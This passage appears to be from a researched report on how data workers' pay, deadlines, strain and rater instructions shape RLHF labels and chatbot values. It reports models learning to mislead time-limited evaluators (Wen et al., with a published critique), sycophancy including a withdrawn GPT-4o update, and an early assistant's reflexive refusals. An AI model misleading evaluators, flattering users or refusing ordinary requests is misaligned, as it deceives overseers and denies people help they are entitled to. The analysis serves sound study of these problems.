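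The seven unconfirmed commitments at Sama support the same objection, though Fairwork found them only because it went back to check. Its repeated assessments also led Sama to change how it counted working time, which should affect what workers earn if managers follow the new policy.

Experience in Bangladesh suggests that inspections work better when someone has to act on the results. Under the Accord, engineers published their findings, and brands had to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs. Boudreau (2024) tested a narrower measure in an experiment with 84 Bangladeshi clothing factories, in which foreign buyers enforced a local law requiring safety committees. The committees became more active, and safety improved slightly.

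Some abuses in data work should be easier for auditors to detect than structural damage to a building. An auditor could take a random sample of a platform's logs, calculate what raters actually earned per hour, and compare that with the cost of living. The auditor would still need to interview workers in confidence, away from their managers, to learn about bullying or fear of joining a union, which would not show up in the logs.

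## How do pay, time limits and strain affect the quality of labels and models?

Clear instructions make labels more accurate, and extra pay sometimes does. Nobody has directly tested whether low pay, short deadlines or distress among raters makes a trained chatbot worse. The main reason to expect some effect is that raters who work under the same conditions may make the same mistakes.

### What wrong choices do to a reward model

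Suppose that careful raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and that tiredness and misclicks reverse a random share e of their choices. A vote for A then appears in the data in two cases. Either the rater preferred A and her choice survived, with probability p(1 − e), or she preferred B and an error reversed it, with probability (1 − p)e. Together:

observed rate = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

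If p is 0.8 and e is 0.2, the observed rate is 0.68. Answer A still has a majority, but its lead over an even split falls from 30 percentage points to 18, which is 1 − 2e = 0.6 times the original lead.

A smaller lead is harder to tell from luck. The standard error of a share measured on n choices is at most 0.5/√n, so a lead equals two standard errors once n reaches about (1/lead)². This takes about 11 choices for a lead of 30 points and 31 for a lead of 18. With an error rate of e, the noisy data must be about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as large to give the same signal, which is 2.8 times here.

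In the invented contract for 500,000 comparisons at 80 cents each, reversing 20% of the choices would leave about as much information as 180,000 clean comparisons. If better conditions cut the reversals to 10%, that would rise to 320,000. The developer could then pay up to $1.42 per comparison and still get as much information per dollar as before.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a careless rater as someone who sometimes chooses at random. Half of these choices match what she would have chosen if she had paid attention, so a rater who ignores 40% of the comparisons reverses 20% of her labels. The paper cites noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets. These rates are hard to interpret because preference data have no answer key, and honest disagreement can look like noise.

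Errors that raters share can make the worse answer win, while random errors only narrow the better answer's lead. Suppose careful raters choose a short, correct answer over a long, wrong one 60% of the time, and hurried raters make 30% of all choices. If the hurried raters choose at random, the short answer still wins 57% of the time (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5). If they all pick the longer answer because it looks thorough, the short one wins only 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.6).

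More data from the same raters would only make the developer more confident in the 42%. The recorded choices don't show whether a rater chose an answer because they were rushed or because they preferred it, so the reward model learns the mistake as if it were a preference.

### Does higher pay buy better labels?

In two experiments on Mechanical Turk, Mason and Watts (2009) found that workers paid more per task did more tasks but did not do them better. The better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so the extra money didn't motivate them to work harder on each task.

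*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) reports a different result from the same platform. The researchers asked 1,000 workers to proofread an article containing 20 planted spelling mistakes, for a base payment of 50 cents. Some workers received an extra dollar regardless of how they did, while others received it only if they found 75% of the mistakes that other workers had found. Under the platform's usual payment terms, workers in either group found about 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers with no bonus.

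Money helped partly because proofreading improves with effort. Customers on Mechanical Turk can also reject work without paying for it, and Ho and colleagues suggest that workers who don't know what will be accepted try harder when more money is at stake. In the earlier experiments, the tasks were easy or the instructions had already given workers an idea of what was expected.

One of their results counts against the claim that secure pay improves quality. When they guaranteed the base payment to anyone who found a single mistake, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer mistakes. Fear of rejection seems to have made workers without the guarantee more careful. But the guarantee also told workers that one mistake was enough, so the experiment can't show what happens when a platform guarantees pay and still asks for thorough work. Among workers with the 75% target, the guarantee made no significant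 difference, so a clear target may have the same effect as the threat of not being paid.

Changing a bonus may affect the quality of work more than the size of the bonus does. According to *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, size alone affected neither quality nor effort. But when workers did two similar tasks in a row, their work improved if the bonus went up for the second task and got worse if it went down. A supplier that cuts its rates in the middle of a project could therefore get worse work, even if workers would have accepted the lower rate at the start.

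*Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2023) compared the effects of bonus pay and clearer instructions. The researchers recruited 307 people on Prolific, a platform that mostly serves researchers, to label 100 photographs of building entrances as accessible or not accessible to wheelchair users. One group got precise rules, for example that a ramp must have a handrail. Another got a vague standard, that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help, and a third got incomplete rules. Half of each group could earn a £3 bonus if at least eight of ten randomly chosen labels were correct.

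| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Precise rules | 85.6% |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% |
| Vague standard | 74.9% |
| Bonus, all instructions | 80.1% |
| No bonus, all instructions | 78.2% |

The bonus significantly improved accuracy only for people with precise rules, who reached 86.7%. If the errors were random, each label from the precise-rules group would be worth about twice as much as one from the vague-standard group, according to the formula above. The bonus would add only about 14% to a label's worth, for up to two-thirds more pay. People with precise rules also found fewer images difficult (14 on average instead of 18), though they took about 15% longer per image.

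The comparison somewhat favours precise rules, because one of the researchers had set the correct answers by following those same rules. Someone given the vague standard was marked wrong for accepting a gentle ramp without a handrail, even if a wheelchair user could get in easily. This is still the right test for a developer that wants labels to match its own definition. It is less suitable for judging chatbot answers, where people disagree about which definition to use (the next section covers the content of rater instructions).

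None of these experiments tests a living wage. The tasks were short, and a dollar more for a few minutes' work is very different from a wage that lets someone stop worrying about rent. The entrance study is also unclear about base pay, which it gives both as £4.50 an hour and as £4.50 for a task that took less than five minutes.

The experiments also don't measure one of the most likely benefits of good pay, that skilled people apply and stay. Ho and colleagues assigned workers to pay groups after they had accepted the task, which is the right way to isolate effort but removes any effect on who takes the job. That effect might be small for simple labels, since people with earlier annotation experience were only about two percentage points more accurate in the entrance study, but it could be much larger for rating legal advice.

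### Do short deadlines produce misleading models?

Checking an answer takes time, so deadlines probably affect quality. Some indirect evidence supports this for labels. On the tasks where bonuses helped, Ho and colleagues found that workers who spent longer also did better work. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) describes an annotation project on Mechanical Turk in which the researchers rejected 49% of submissions, often because the worker had not given a meaningful explanation. Approved submissions took three minutes on average, and the published averages imply that rejected ones took about 1 minute 40 seconds.

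The time limit in that project was six minutes, so it probably didn't cause the hurry. Pay per task gives people a reason to work fast however much time they have. Careless workers may simply be quicker, and more time might not have improved their work.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment in which people judged trained models under a time limit. The researchers used RLHF on small models for two tasks, which were answering a question about a long story and arguing for the answer, and writing a program. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program.

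After RLHF, the models were hardly more correct, but evaluators approved of their output 6 to 14 percentage points more often. Evaluators accepted 70% of wrong answers about stories, up from 47%, when the reward model was trained on general preference data. They also accepted 48% of wrong programs, up from 30%.

Wen and colleagues' time limits applied to the people who tested the models. The training feedback came from judges with no time limit, votes on Chatbot Arena (a website where users compare two models' answers) and automatic tests of the programs, so the study doesn't show that rushed raters taught the models to mislead. Wen and colleagues also didn't vary the limits, so their results can't show what difference an extra three minutes would have made.

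Later work also cast doubt on the main result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model for the story task was never given the story. The model in training received only the beginning, which was too little to answer the question in 86% to 88% of cases. In those cases it could learn only to sound convincing, because it couldn't find the right answer.

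Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the three training set-ups with a newer model, the full text and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the signs of misleading behaviour disappeared. In their rerun of the original set-up, accuracy had fallen while the reward rose. When they kept the newer model but removed the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall in this way. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators, so the original result, particularly for programs, might still hold.

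Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* records that they wanted to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. This is reasonable to study, since the stories average about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and would take most people around 15 minutes to read, so a rater with three minutes could read about a fifth. But a reward model that sees none of the story can't catch any of the false claims that a rater could find by reading a fifth of it or searching it for a quotation.

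Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in deployed products whose developers trained on feedback from users. It is still unknown how much a tighter deadline for paid raters adds to this danger.

### When the worker asks a chatbot

A worker paid a fixed amount per task can finish sooner by pasting the task into a chatbot. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They used keystroke data and a program that recognises chatbot text to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a chatbot.

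A follow-up on Prolific, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), put the share at about a third. In a second experiment with 720 workers, the share was 27.6% when the researchers did nothing to prevent chatbot use. It fell to 15.9% when they told workers directly not to use chatbots and showed the abstract as an image so that workers couldn't copy the text.

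*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports newer measurements from a survey about drones and privacy, run in July and August 2025. Xu and Malkin flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk as chatbot users, in groups of about 50 people each. They could not confirm who had used a chatbot, and their definition includes people who only corrected their grammar with one. The Prolific figure does not show a decline since 2023, because giving an opinion is much easier than summarising a medical paper. Both figures may be out of date, because agents that can fill in a whole survey on their own were not yet generally available.

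Low pay alone does not explain why workers use chatbots. Xu and Malkin paid $1.25 for a five-minute survey on both platforms. That is $15 an hour, the median wage in the American survey of data workers, yet most people on Mechanical Turk apparently used a chatbot. None of these studies randomly varied pay to see whether chatbot use changed.

Pasted text isn't always worse. In the follow-up on Prolific, summaries that looked machine-written kept 40% of the essential keywords, compared with 31% for the others, and workers whom the researchers had told not to use chatbots kept fewer. But these summaries were also much more alike, so they might satisfy a developer that only wants good summaries but are a poor substitute for a range of human judgements. If hundreds of raters consult the same chatbot, they will share its mistakes, and averaging their answers will not remove them.

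These studies all involved writing, so their results apply most directly to people who write model answers or explain their ratings, and less directly to people who choose the better of two replies. AI-generated ratings are not inherently bad data, since developers also use AI feedback deliberately. They are a problem here because the developer believes it has bought human judgement and may use the ratings to check the same models that produced them.

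Attempts to catch chatbot use can also harm honest workers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, a 2026 survey of researchers who use crowdsourcing, found that 44 of 100 who had collected free text this way had seen chatbot-written answers. Of those 44, 17 had rejected submissions and 17 had blocked workers, though the signs they relied on are often impossible to verify. A worker who writes polished prose could lose her pay, and on Mechanical Turk a rejection also lowers the approval rating that many customers check.

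### Hidden test questions and bonuses

A supplier could ask an expert to check a sample of each rater's choices, but this works badly when the answers are close in quality. Suppose careful people choose A over B 70% of the time. Two of them will agree on only 58% of such comparisons, and a rater who chooses at random 40% of the time will still agree with the expert on about 55%. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that on three of the four datasets they examined, an expert would need to check between 100 and 500 choices per rater to identify careless work reliably, so many that the supplier might as well hire experts to do the rating.

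They propose showing raters some comparisons twice. If a careful rater repeats her own choice 95% of the time, someone who chooses at random on 40% of comparisons will do so only 77% of the time, a much larger gap. However, this method catches only inconsistency. A rater who always picks the longer answer will pass, even though consistent errors like hers do the most damage to a reward model.

Hidden test questions, also called golden questions, can catch her if the supplier includes cases where the longer answer is clearly wrong. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) recommend comparisons that have a clear answer and look like the rest of the work. They select comparisons for which an existing reward model has very high confidence, and suggest that experts then review them. The review matters because a reward model that has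 learned to prefer long answers will select bad test questions with high confidence.

They tested the idea on 90 people on Prolific. Raters who got all the hidden questions right were also more accurate on the rest of the work than those who missed one. The gap was wider than with obvious attention checks such as "Please select the first option". This shows that hidden questions help identify careful raters, but it isn't evidence that the questions made anyone more careful.

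A supplier can influence effort by tying a bonus to the test. In the simplest contract, everyone gets a base wage and those who pass get a fixed extra sum. Raters respond by doing just enough to pass. With only a few test questions, a sensible rater leaves a safety margin in case of bad luck. With more questions, luck matters less, and she can relax until her accuracy is barely above the pass mark. The supplier can raise the pass mark to compensate, but it still gains from extra testing much more slowly than ordinary statistics would suggest.

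A bonus that rises steadily with measured quality avoids some of this, because even a little more care earns more money. In the model that Liu, Wang and colleagues use, quadrupling the number of checks cuts the shortfall from an ideal contract to about a quarter of its original size with this kind of bonus, but only to about half with a pass mark.

Pass marks can be harsh for workers too. Suppose a rater gets 97% of test questions right on average but needs 98%, the lower end of the targets that GIZ reported. On a 50-question test, she can make only one mistake, so she will fail about 44% of the time without becoming any less careful. That is a serious risk for someone who depends on the bonus to pay rent, and the supplier learns little about her work from the result.

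Another approach pays raters for predicting what their peers will say. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* reports an experiment in which this made workers more accurate than a control group. The approach suits questions with a right answer, but on questions of taste or values it would reward raters for hiding a minority view.

### Can distress change what raters prefer?

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that raters under prolonged strain may come to favour replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation and delay practical advice. This could happen when the prompts concern suicide or abuse, or when a rater has just finished a shift labelling violent material.

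They acknowledge that direct evidence is lacking. The documented harm comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, and nobody has shown that this harm altered the choices of people who rate chatbots. They propose a hypothesis and a way to test it.

Suppose raters make a fraction f of their choices under strain, and strain raises the probability of choosing the comforting reply by δ. The observed share of choices going to that reply then rises by f × δ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% in favor of the comforting reply. Adding more raters under the same conditions would not remove this bias.

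A reward model that fits this exactly will score the comforting reply 0.12 higher. The effect on the chatbot depends on λ, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The standard formula multiplies the odds of the comforting reply relative to the other by exp(0.12/λ). The odds rise by 13% when λ is 1 and more than triple when λ is 0.1.

Shared conditions also make the data less informative than they look. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between choices within a group is 0.1, the raters provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. The 0.1 is illustrative, and nobody has measured this correlation for raters. Correlation within groups doesn't change the average shift, but it makes the shift harder to detect.

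The direction of the effect is the least certain part of the hypothesis. Exhausted raters might prefer warm answers, but they might also grow impatient with them, or stop reading and click at random. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for signs in finished models, such as unusual warmth in replies to distressed users but not to factual questions, though they acknowledge that a developer could produce the same pattern on purpose. A more convincing test would track whether individual raters' choices change as they see more disturbing material, but only companies and their suppliers have the records needed to do this.

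### What reaches the trained model?

| Condition | Labels | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules | Better accuracy in a randomised experiment | Not tested |
| Higher pay or bonuses | Better on some tasks, no effect on others | Not tested |
| Short deadlines | Plausible, with indirect evidence | Plausible; the best-known experiment did not vary them |
| Undisclosed chatbot use | More uniform text in writing tasks | Plausible |
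| Distress | Plausible | Plausible |

Experiments indicate that wrong labels harm models, whatever their cause. Liu, Wang and colleagues reproduce results from Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), who found that models for summarising and dialogue performed worse as the share of wrong preferences rose. But Gao and colleagues added the errors themselves. Since other evidence shows that poor conditions cause errors, it is reasonable to argue that poor conditions harm models, though nobody has traced the effect all the way from a rater's contract to a chatbot's answers.

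Outsiders would find it hard to trace a fault in a finished model to one group of workers. Even developers can rarely do so, because they mix choices from many raters with data produced by other models. Developers can also remove choices that look wrong, for instance because a reward model confidently predicts the opposite. This filtering works reasonably well against random errors. But if most raters share a mistake, the reward model will have learned it too, and the filter can remove the choices of the few raters who avoided it.

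## How do raters' instructions and the choice of raters shape a model's values?

Raters who have good pay, enough time and clear rules can still disagree about which answer is better. The developer influences the result by writing the instructions, picking the raters and deciding what to do with their disagreements. Experiments show that these choices can change how small trained models behave. In today's commercial chatbots, the developer's written principles have probably replaced much of the influence that raters' judgement once had, but nobody outside the companies can measure how much.

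In this section, a model's values are the priorities it shows in its answers, for example in when it refuses, what it treats as offensive and how readily it agrees with the user.

### What are raters for?

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three accounts of what raters contribute, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

When raters serve as an extension of the developer, they judge the thousands of answers it has no time to judge itself. In this role, they should choose what the developer would have chosen, and the developer can overrule them whenever it disagrees.

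When ratings serve as evidence, a rater tells the developer something it doesn't already know. This can be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether its members find a word offensive. A developer that ignored a doctor's correction would be making a mistake, even though it wrote the instructions and pays the doctor.

When raters act as authorities, they get to decide because of who they are. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature", a random or representative group whose decisions the developer has agreed to follow. A single rater does not have this authority. This approach suits questions on which reasonable people keep disagreeing.

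| Account | Whom to choose | What to ask | What to do about disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Treat it as error and check it against the developer's own labels |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Usually follow the majority |
| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample, or good judges of opinion | Would most people find this offensive? | Keep the proportions |
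| Authority | A random or representative group | Should the system be able to write this? | Apply a fair decision rule, which may be majority vote |

Suppose 60 out of 100 raters call a joke offensive and 40 don't. If the raters' role is to extend the developer's own judgment, the developer compares their answers with its own view and may discard the 60. If the question had a factual answer and each rater independently had a 60% chance of getting it right, a majority of about 100 raters would be right roughly 98% of the time, so the developer could safely ignore the other 40. If the developer wants to know what the community thinks, it should record the 60–40 split, because recording only "offensive" loses much of that information. If the raters have the authority to decide, the 60 might win by majority vote, but that may not be fair if the joke is about a group that makes up 5% of the raters.

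Problems arise when a developer mixes these accounts. For example, a developer may want a range of opinions while its supplier screens raters with hidden test questions. People with minority views can then be removed as raters, and the developer loses the opinions it was paying for. Coyne also warns about companies that present their raters as independent experts or representatives of the public while keeping control of the outcome. This makes the raters seem partly responsible for a harmful answer, even though the developer has kept most of the responsibility.

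Coyne proposes collecting separate ratings for each quality. The developer could settle matters of style itself, ask experts about facts, survey a sample of the community about offensiveness and let a representative group decide on political controversies. This is sensible, but somebody still has to decide what happens when an accurate, helpful answer is also offensive or dangerous. Coyne leaves that question open, and in practice the developer usually answers it in the rater instructions.

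### The same two answers under opposite instructions

A user says they have locked themselves out of their flat and asks how to pick the lock. Answer A explains how, while Answer B declines and suggests a locksmith. A rater told to put helpfulness first should choose A, but one told to put avoiding harm first should probably choose B, because the user could be a burglar.

If answers A and B start with equal scores, a vote for A raises A's score relative to B's, and a vote for B lowers it by the same amount.

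Now suppose that 80% of raters choose the answer their instructions favour. A reward model that fits their choices exactly will end up with these differences in score:

- helpfulness first: rA − rB = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39
- avoiding harm first: rA − rB = ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39

If the starting model gives the two answers equally often, and the penalty λ for moving away from it is 1, the first chatbot will explain lock-picking 80% of the time and the second 20%. With a penalty of 0.5, the figures are 94% and 6%. The same people, working with the same care, could have rated the answers for both chatbots.

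If the developer pools equal amounts of data collected under each instruction, the votes cancel out and the reward model learns no preference between the two answers. A developer could do this by accident if it changes its instructions halfway through a project.

### How OpenAI instructed its raters in 2022

OpenAI changed its raters' priorities between training and evaluating InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report that raters put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The researchers considered truthfulness and harmlessness more important, but had put off the difficult decisions involved in training a model to refuse requests.

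The evaluation instructions made an exception that let raters favour an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the stakes were high, as in medical or legal advice. A rater judging the lock-picking answers would have to decide how harmful the explanation was, and two careful people could disagree.

The finished model usually did what users asked, even when this could cause harm. When users explicitly asked for toxic text, its output was much more toxic than that of GPT-3, the model OpenAI had started from. One would expect this from putting helpfulness first, but OpenAI didn't train a second model with the opposite priority, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions.

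Ouyang and colleagues suspected that another instruction to raters, to reward answers that acknowledged uncertainty, had made the model hedge too much. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately.

OpenAI's raters served almost as an extension of its researchers. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, because they wrote the raters' instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, using a rough cutoff of 75% agreement with the researchers, both on which texts were sensitive and on which answers were better.

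Coyne objects that raters told to look for "helpful, truthful, and harmless" answers can't tell whether to apply company policy, their own standards or the community's. This is a little harsh, since the instructions define each word and give examples. But he has a point about borderline cases, where the instructions have raters consider which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which depends on their own preferences.

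The screening may not have mattered much. A second group of raters, whom OpenAI hired from the same vendors without the screening test, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. In another test, OpenAI divided its raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the raters they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy and the choices of the remaining group with 69.6% accuracy, so they had learned more than the quirks of individuals. However, this test can't detect a bias that all the groups shared, whether it came from the instructions or from the way OpenAI recruited the raters.

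### How Anthropic left the words open

Anthropic mostly let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The researchers selected workers for the quality and variety of their conversations with the model, and did not filter them by how well their ratings agreed. They hoped that data from a diverse crowd would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

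Coyne counts this as evidence, because the workers contributed judgements of their own. But the crowd was small. When the researchers reviewed their most prolific workers, they found that roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. Workers and researchers agreed on about 63% of the comparisons they both judged. (Lodoen and Orchard give this figure as agreement among the workers themselves.)

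Anthropic still influenced the results through the design of the task. In ordinary conversations, workers chose the more helpful answer. In red-teaming, where they tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour, they chose the more harmful answer, and the researchers trained the reward model to score it lower. A reward model trained mainly on one of these datasets did much worse than chance on the other. This can happen because, as in the lock-picking example, a reward model that has learned to favour compliance will also favour it when the request is dangerous.

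Early versions of the chatbot also recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this partly to the red-teaming task, in which workers picked the worst answer. The model learned from the data what to avoid, but the data contained little about what an excellent reply to a harmful request looks like. A flat refusal was an easy way to get a high score. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests, and they recommended that other developers mainly ask workers to pick the better answer.

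Coyne criticises Anthropic for discussing hard cases with its workers on Slack, which he thinks diluted their independent judgement. Bai and colleagues instead describe the channel as a way to check that pay was fair and to hear about problems. The instruction to choose the worse answer better shows how a developer can shape the data while leaving the key words undefined.

### Can a change of layout alter the labels?

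In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues randomly assigned 917 Americans to five versions of a labelling task. All five versions gave the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language and used the same 3,000 tweets. Only the layout and the order of the questions differed.

When people judged tweets for hate speech and offensive language on the same screen, they marked 26.8% as hate speech. When they first checked all their tweets for hate speech and then went through them again for offensive language, they marked 33.5% as hate speech, a quarter more. The share they called offensive ranged from 51.6% to 59.0%.

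The researchers then trained separate copies of BERT, a small language model, on the labels from each version. Accuracy at recognising offensive language, averaged over tweets with and without the label, ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% and was lowest with labels from the one-screen version. The models' predictions differed, but a model was no better at predicting labels from its own version of the task than labels from the others, so the experiment doesn't show that each model had learned a distinct standard.

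In the versions with two full rounds, people marked fewer tweets when a question came in the second round rather than the first. Kern and colleagues suggest that fatigue may have lowered the quality of the second round. If so, working conditions partly explain what looks like an effect of task design.

Examples in the instructions can also influence people who write training data. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined 14 datasets of test questions for language models. On average, 73% of the examples in the instructions followed one dominant pattern, and so did about 61% of the questions that workers wrote. For one dataset, 36% of the examples asked for a name with wording such as "What is the name", and workers used that pattern in well over half of their questions.

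To test whether the pattern was simply natural for the task, the researchers compared questions that workers wrote with and without examples for two of the datasets. The pattern was much less common in the questions written without examples.

Models trained only on questions that followed the pattern scored 55.9 on similar questions and 42.2 on the rest. The gap was smaller for larger models, which scored 54.5 and 50.0. These models were tiny by current standards, so the problem may be less serious today. The study concerns written questions, so its results apply more directly to people who write model answers or rubrics than to those who choose between two replies. An expert who sees only cautious sample rubrics may well write cautious ones, though nobody has tested this.

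### Does it matter who the raters are?

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how the choice of raters shapes a model in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to each rate five answers to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, giving 27,375 ratings. They then trained seven open models on ratings from different groups, using equal numbers from the groups they compared.

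| Ratings used for training | Difference in the trained models |
|---|---|
| Women instead of men | 3.5 points lower toxicity |
| Liberals instead of conservatives | 4.9 points higher emotional awareness |
| White instead of Black participants | 4.6 points higher emotional awareness |

The differences, in percentage points averaged over the seven models, are modest but statistically significant. Training on one quality did not noticeably change the other.

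The results for emotional awareness seem odd because conservative and Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants did. Generous ratings may have changed the models less during training, or the scoring may have favoured one group's idea of emotional awareness. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the trained models' answers. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but its own values may have affected the scores.

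People within each group also disagreed a lot. Agreement on toxicity ratings within the groups was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A developer therefore can't assume that hiring one conservative or one woman captures the group's view.

How the researchers handled disagreement among raters made a larger difference than whose ratings they used. Compared with the untrained models, keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 24.2 points, majority voting reduced it by 15.8, and using only answers on which all raters agreed reduced it by 3.9.

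Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between raters is useful information, but their comparison partly reflects how much data each method keeps. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the answers, so requiring full agreement discards most of them. Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer because both leave at most one rating per answer, and averaging achieved a 22.9-point reduction. This supports their conclusion, at least for ratings on a five-point scale, where an average preserves how strongly people feel.

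*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) suggests that hiring many raters from a region does not guarantee that models will share its views. The study treats each model as an extra annotator in content moderation and measures which demographic group's labels are closest to the model's. In most comparisons, the models were closest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and furthest from men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa. When the researchers built the models' profiles from the same dataset as the human annotators' profiles, the closest group varied by model.

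Many data workers live in Sub-Saharan Africa, and many of them are young. If raters passed their own values on to models, we would expect the models' values to match theirs more closely. But the study doesn't establish who rated these particular models, and the young men in its sample may think differently from data workers in Nairobi. The result is consistent with the extension account, in which raters apply the developer's standards, but also with pretraining text having much more influence than raters.

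### Why do chatbots flatter people?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what the user already believes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk summarise three earlier studies of it. Perez and colleagues found that it tends to increase with model size. Sharma and colleagues found it in several commercial assistants, and also found that in existing preference data, people were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's views. Shapira and colleagues worked out mathematically when training amplifies such a preference.

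A slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model. Suppose a user is mistaken, and the starting model agrees with the mistake in 40% of its answers. If raters choose an agreeing answer over an otherwise equal one 55% of the time, the reward model will score it about 0.2 higher. Under the standard formula, the trained model will then agree 50% of the time if the penalty λ is 0.5, and 83% of the time if λ is 0.1.

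But real answers usually differ in more than whether they agree with the user. In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, whether training increases or reduces flattery at first depends on whether the model's agreeing answers score higher on average than its other answers. If the agreeing answers also tend to be vague, and raters dislike vagueness, training could reduce flattery even though raters enjoy agreement.

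An instruction to penalise false agreement can help only if the rater can tell that the user is wrong. Anthropic told its workers in 2022 that "lying isn't helpful", yet they often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic hadn't expected the workers to do much fact-checking. A developer that wants raters to follow such an instruction has to give them enough time to check facts, or hire people who already know the subject.

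Feedback from users may encourage flattery more than feedback from paid raters, who have less reason to enjoy hearing that the user is right. ChatGPT sometimes asks users to choose between two answers, and Lodoen and Orchard presume that OpenAI uses these choices to train reward models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

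### What do leaked instructions reveal?

Companies seldom publish their current rater instructions, so most of what outsiders know comes from leaks. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported a change in the guidelines for GlobalLogic contractors who rated Google's Gemini. The contractors previously had to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked, for example in coding or mathematics. Under the new guidelines, they had to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the relevant knowledge.

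Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but help it measure, in aggregate, how well its systems work. This is a reasonable defence for ratings of style, which don't require medical training. It is much weaker for ratings of accuracy, since a rater who doesn't understand an answer provides little evidence that it is true. Outsiders can't tell from the leak whether Gemini became less accurate, because they don't know how much weight Google gave these ratings or whether experts checked them.

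In February 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI's training material for its "tutors", the data workers who help train its chatbot Grok, included an instruction to watch for "woke ideology" in answers. Some workers thought the company was favouring right-wing views. xAI did not respond to the publication's request for comment.

This is a clear case of extension, in which the company tells raters which political judgements to make. A defender could say that pretraining or earlier ratings had already given chatbots a political slant, which raters can't correct unless someone describes it. On Coyne's view, a developer has the best reason to let a representative group decide when the issue is politically controversial.

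The material shows what xAI wanted, but not how far Grok's answers changed as a result. A company can also change a chatbot's behaviour without new ratings, by editing the written instructions the model receives with each conversation. When Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025, xAI blamed a change to such instructions and said the underlying model was not the cause.

### How much of a model's values comes from raters now?

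Nobody can say what percentage of a model's values comes from raters, because the stages of training depend on one another. Pretraining determines which answers the model is likely to produce, and ratings then make some of them more common. With the 80% preference from the lock-picking example and a penalty weight λ of 1, an answer that the starting model gives once in 1,000 attempts would appear only about four times in 1,000 after training. A weaker penalty would allow a larger change but might also produce more answers that score well but read badly.

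With relatively few human judgements and little computing, OpenAI changed its model's behaviour a great deal. Its main RLHF run for InstructGPT used less than 2% as much computing as the pretraining of GPT-3, yet raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size.

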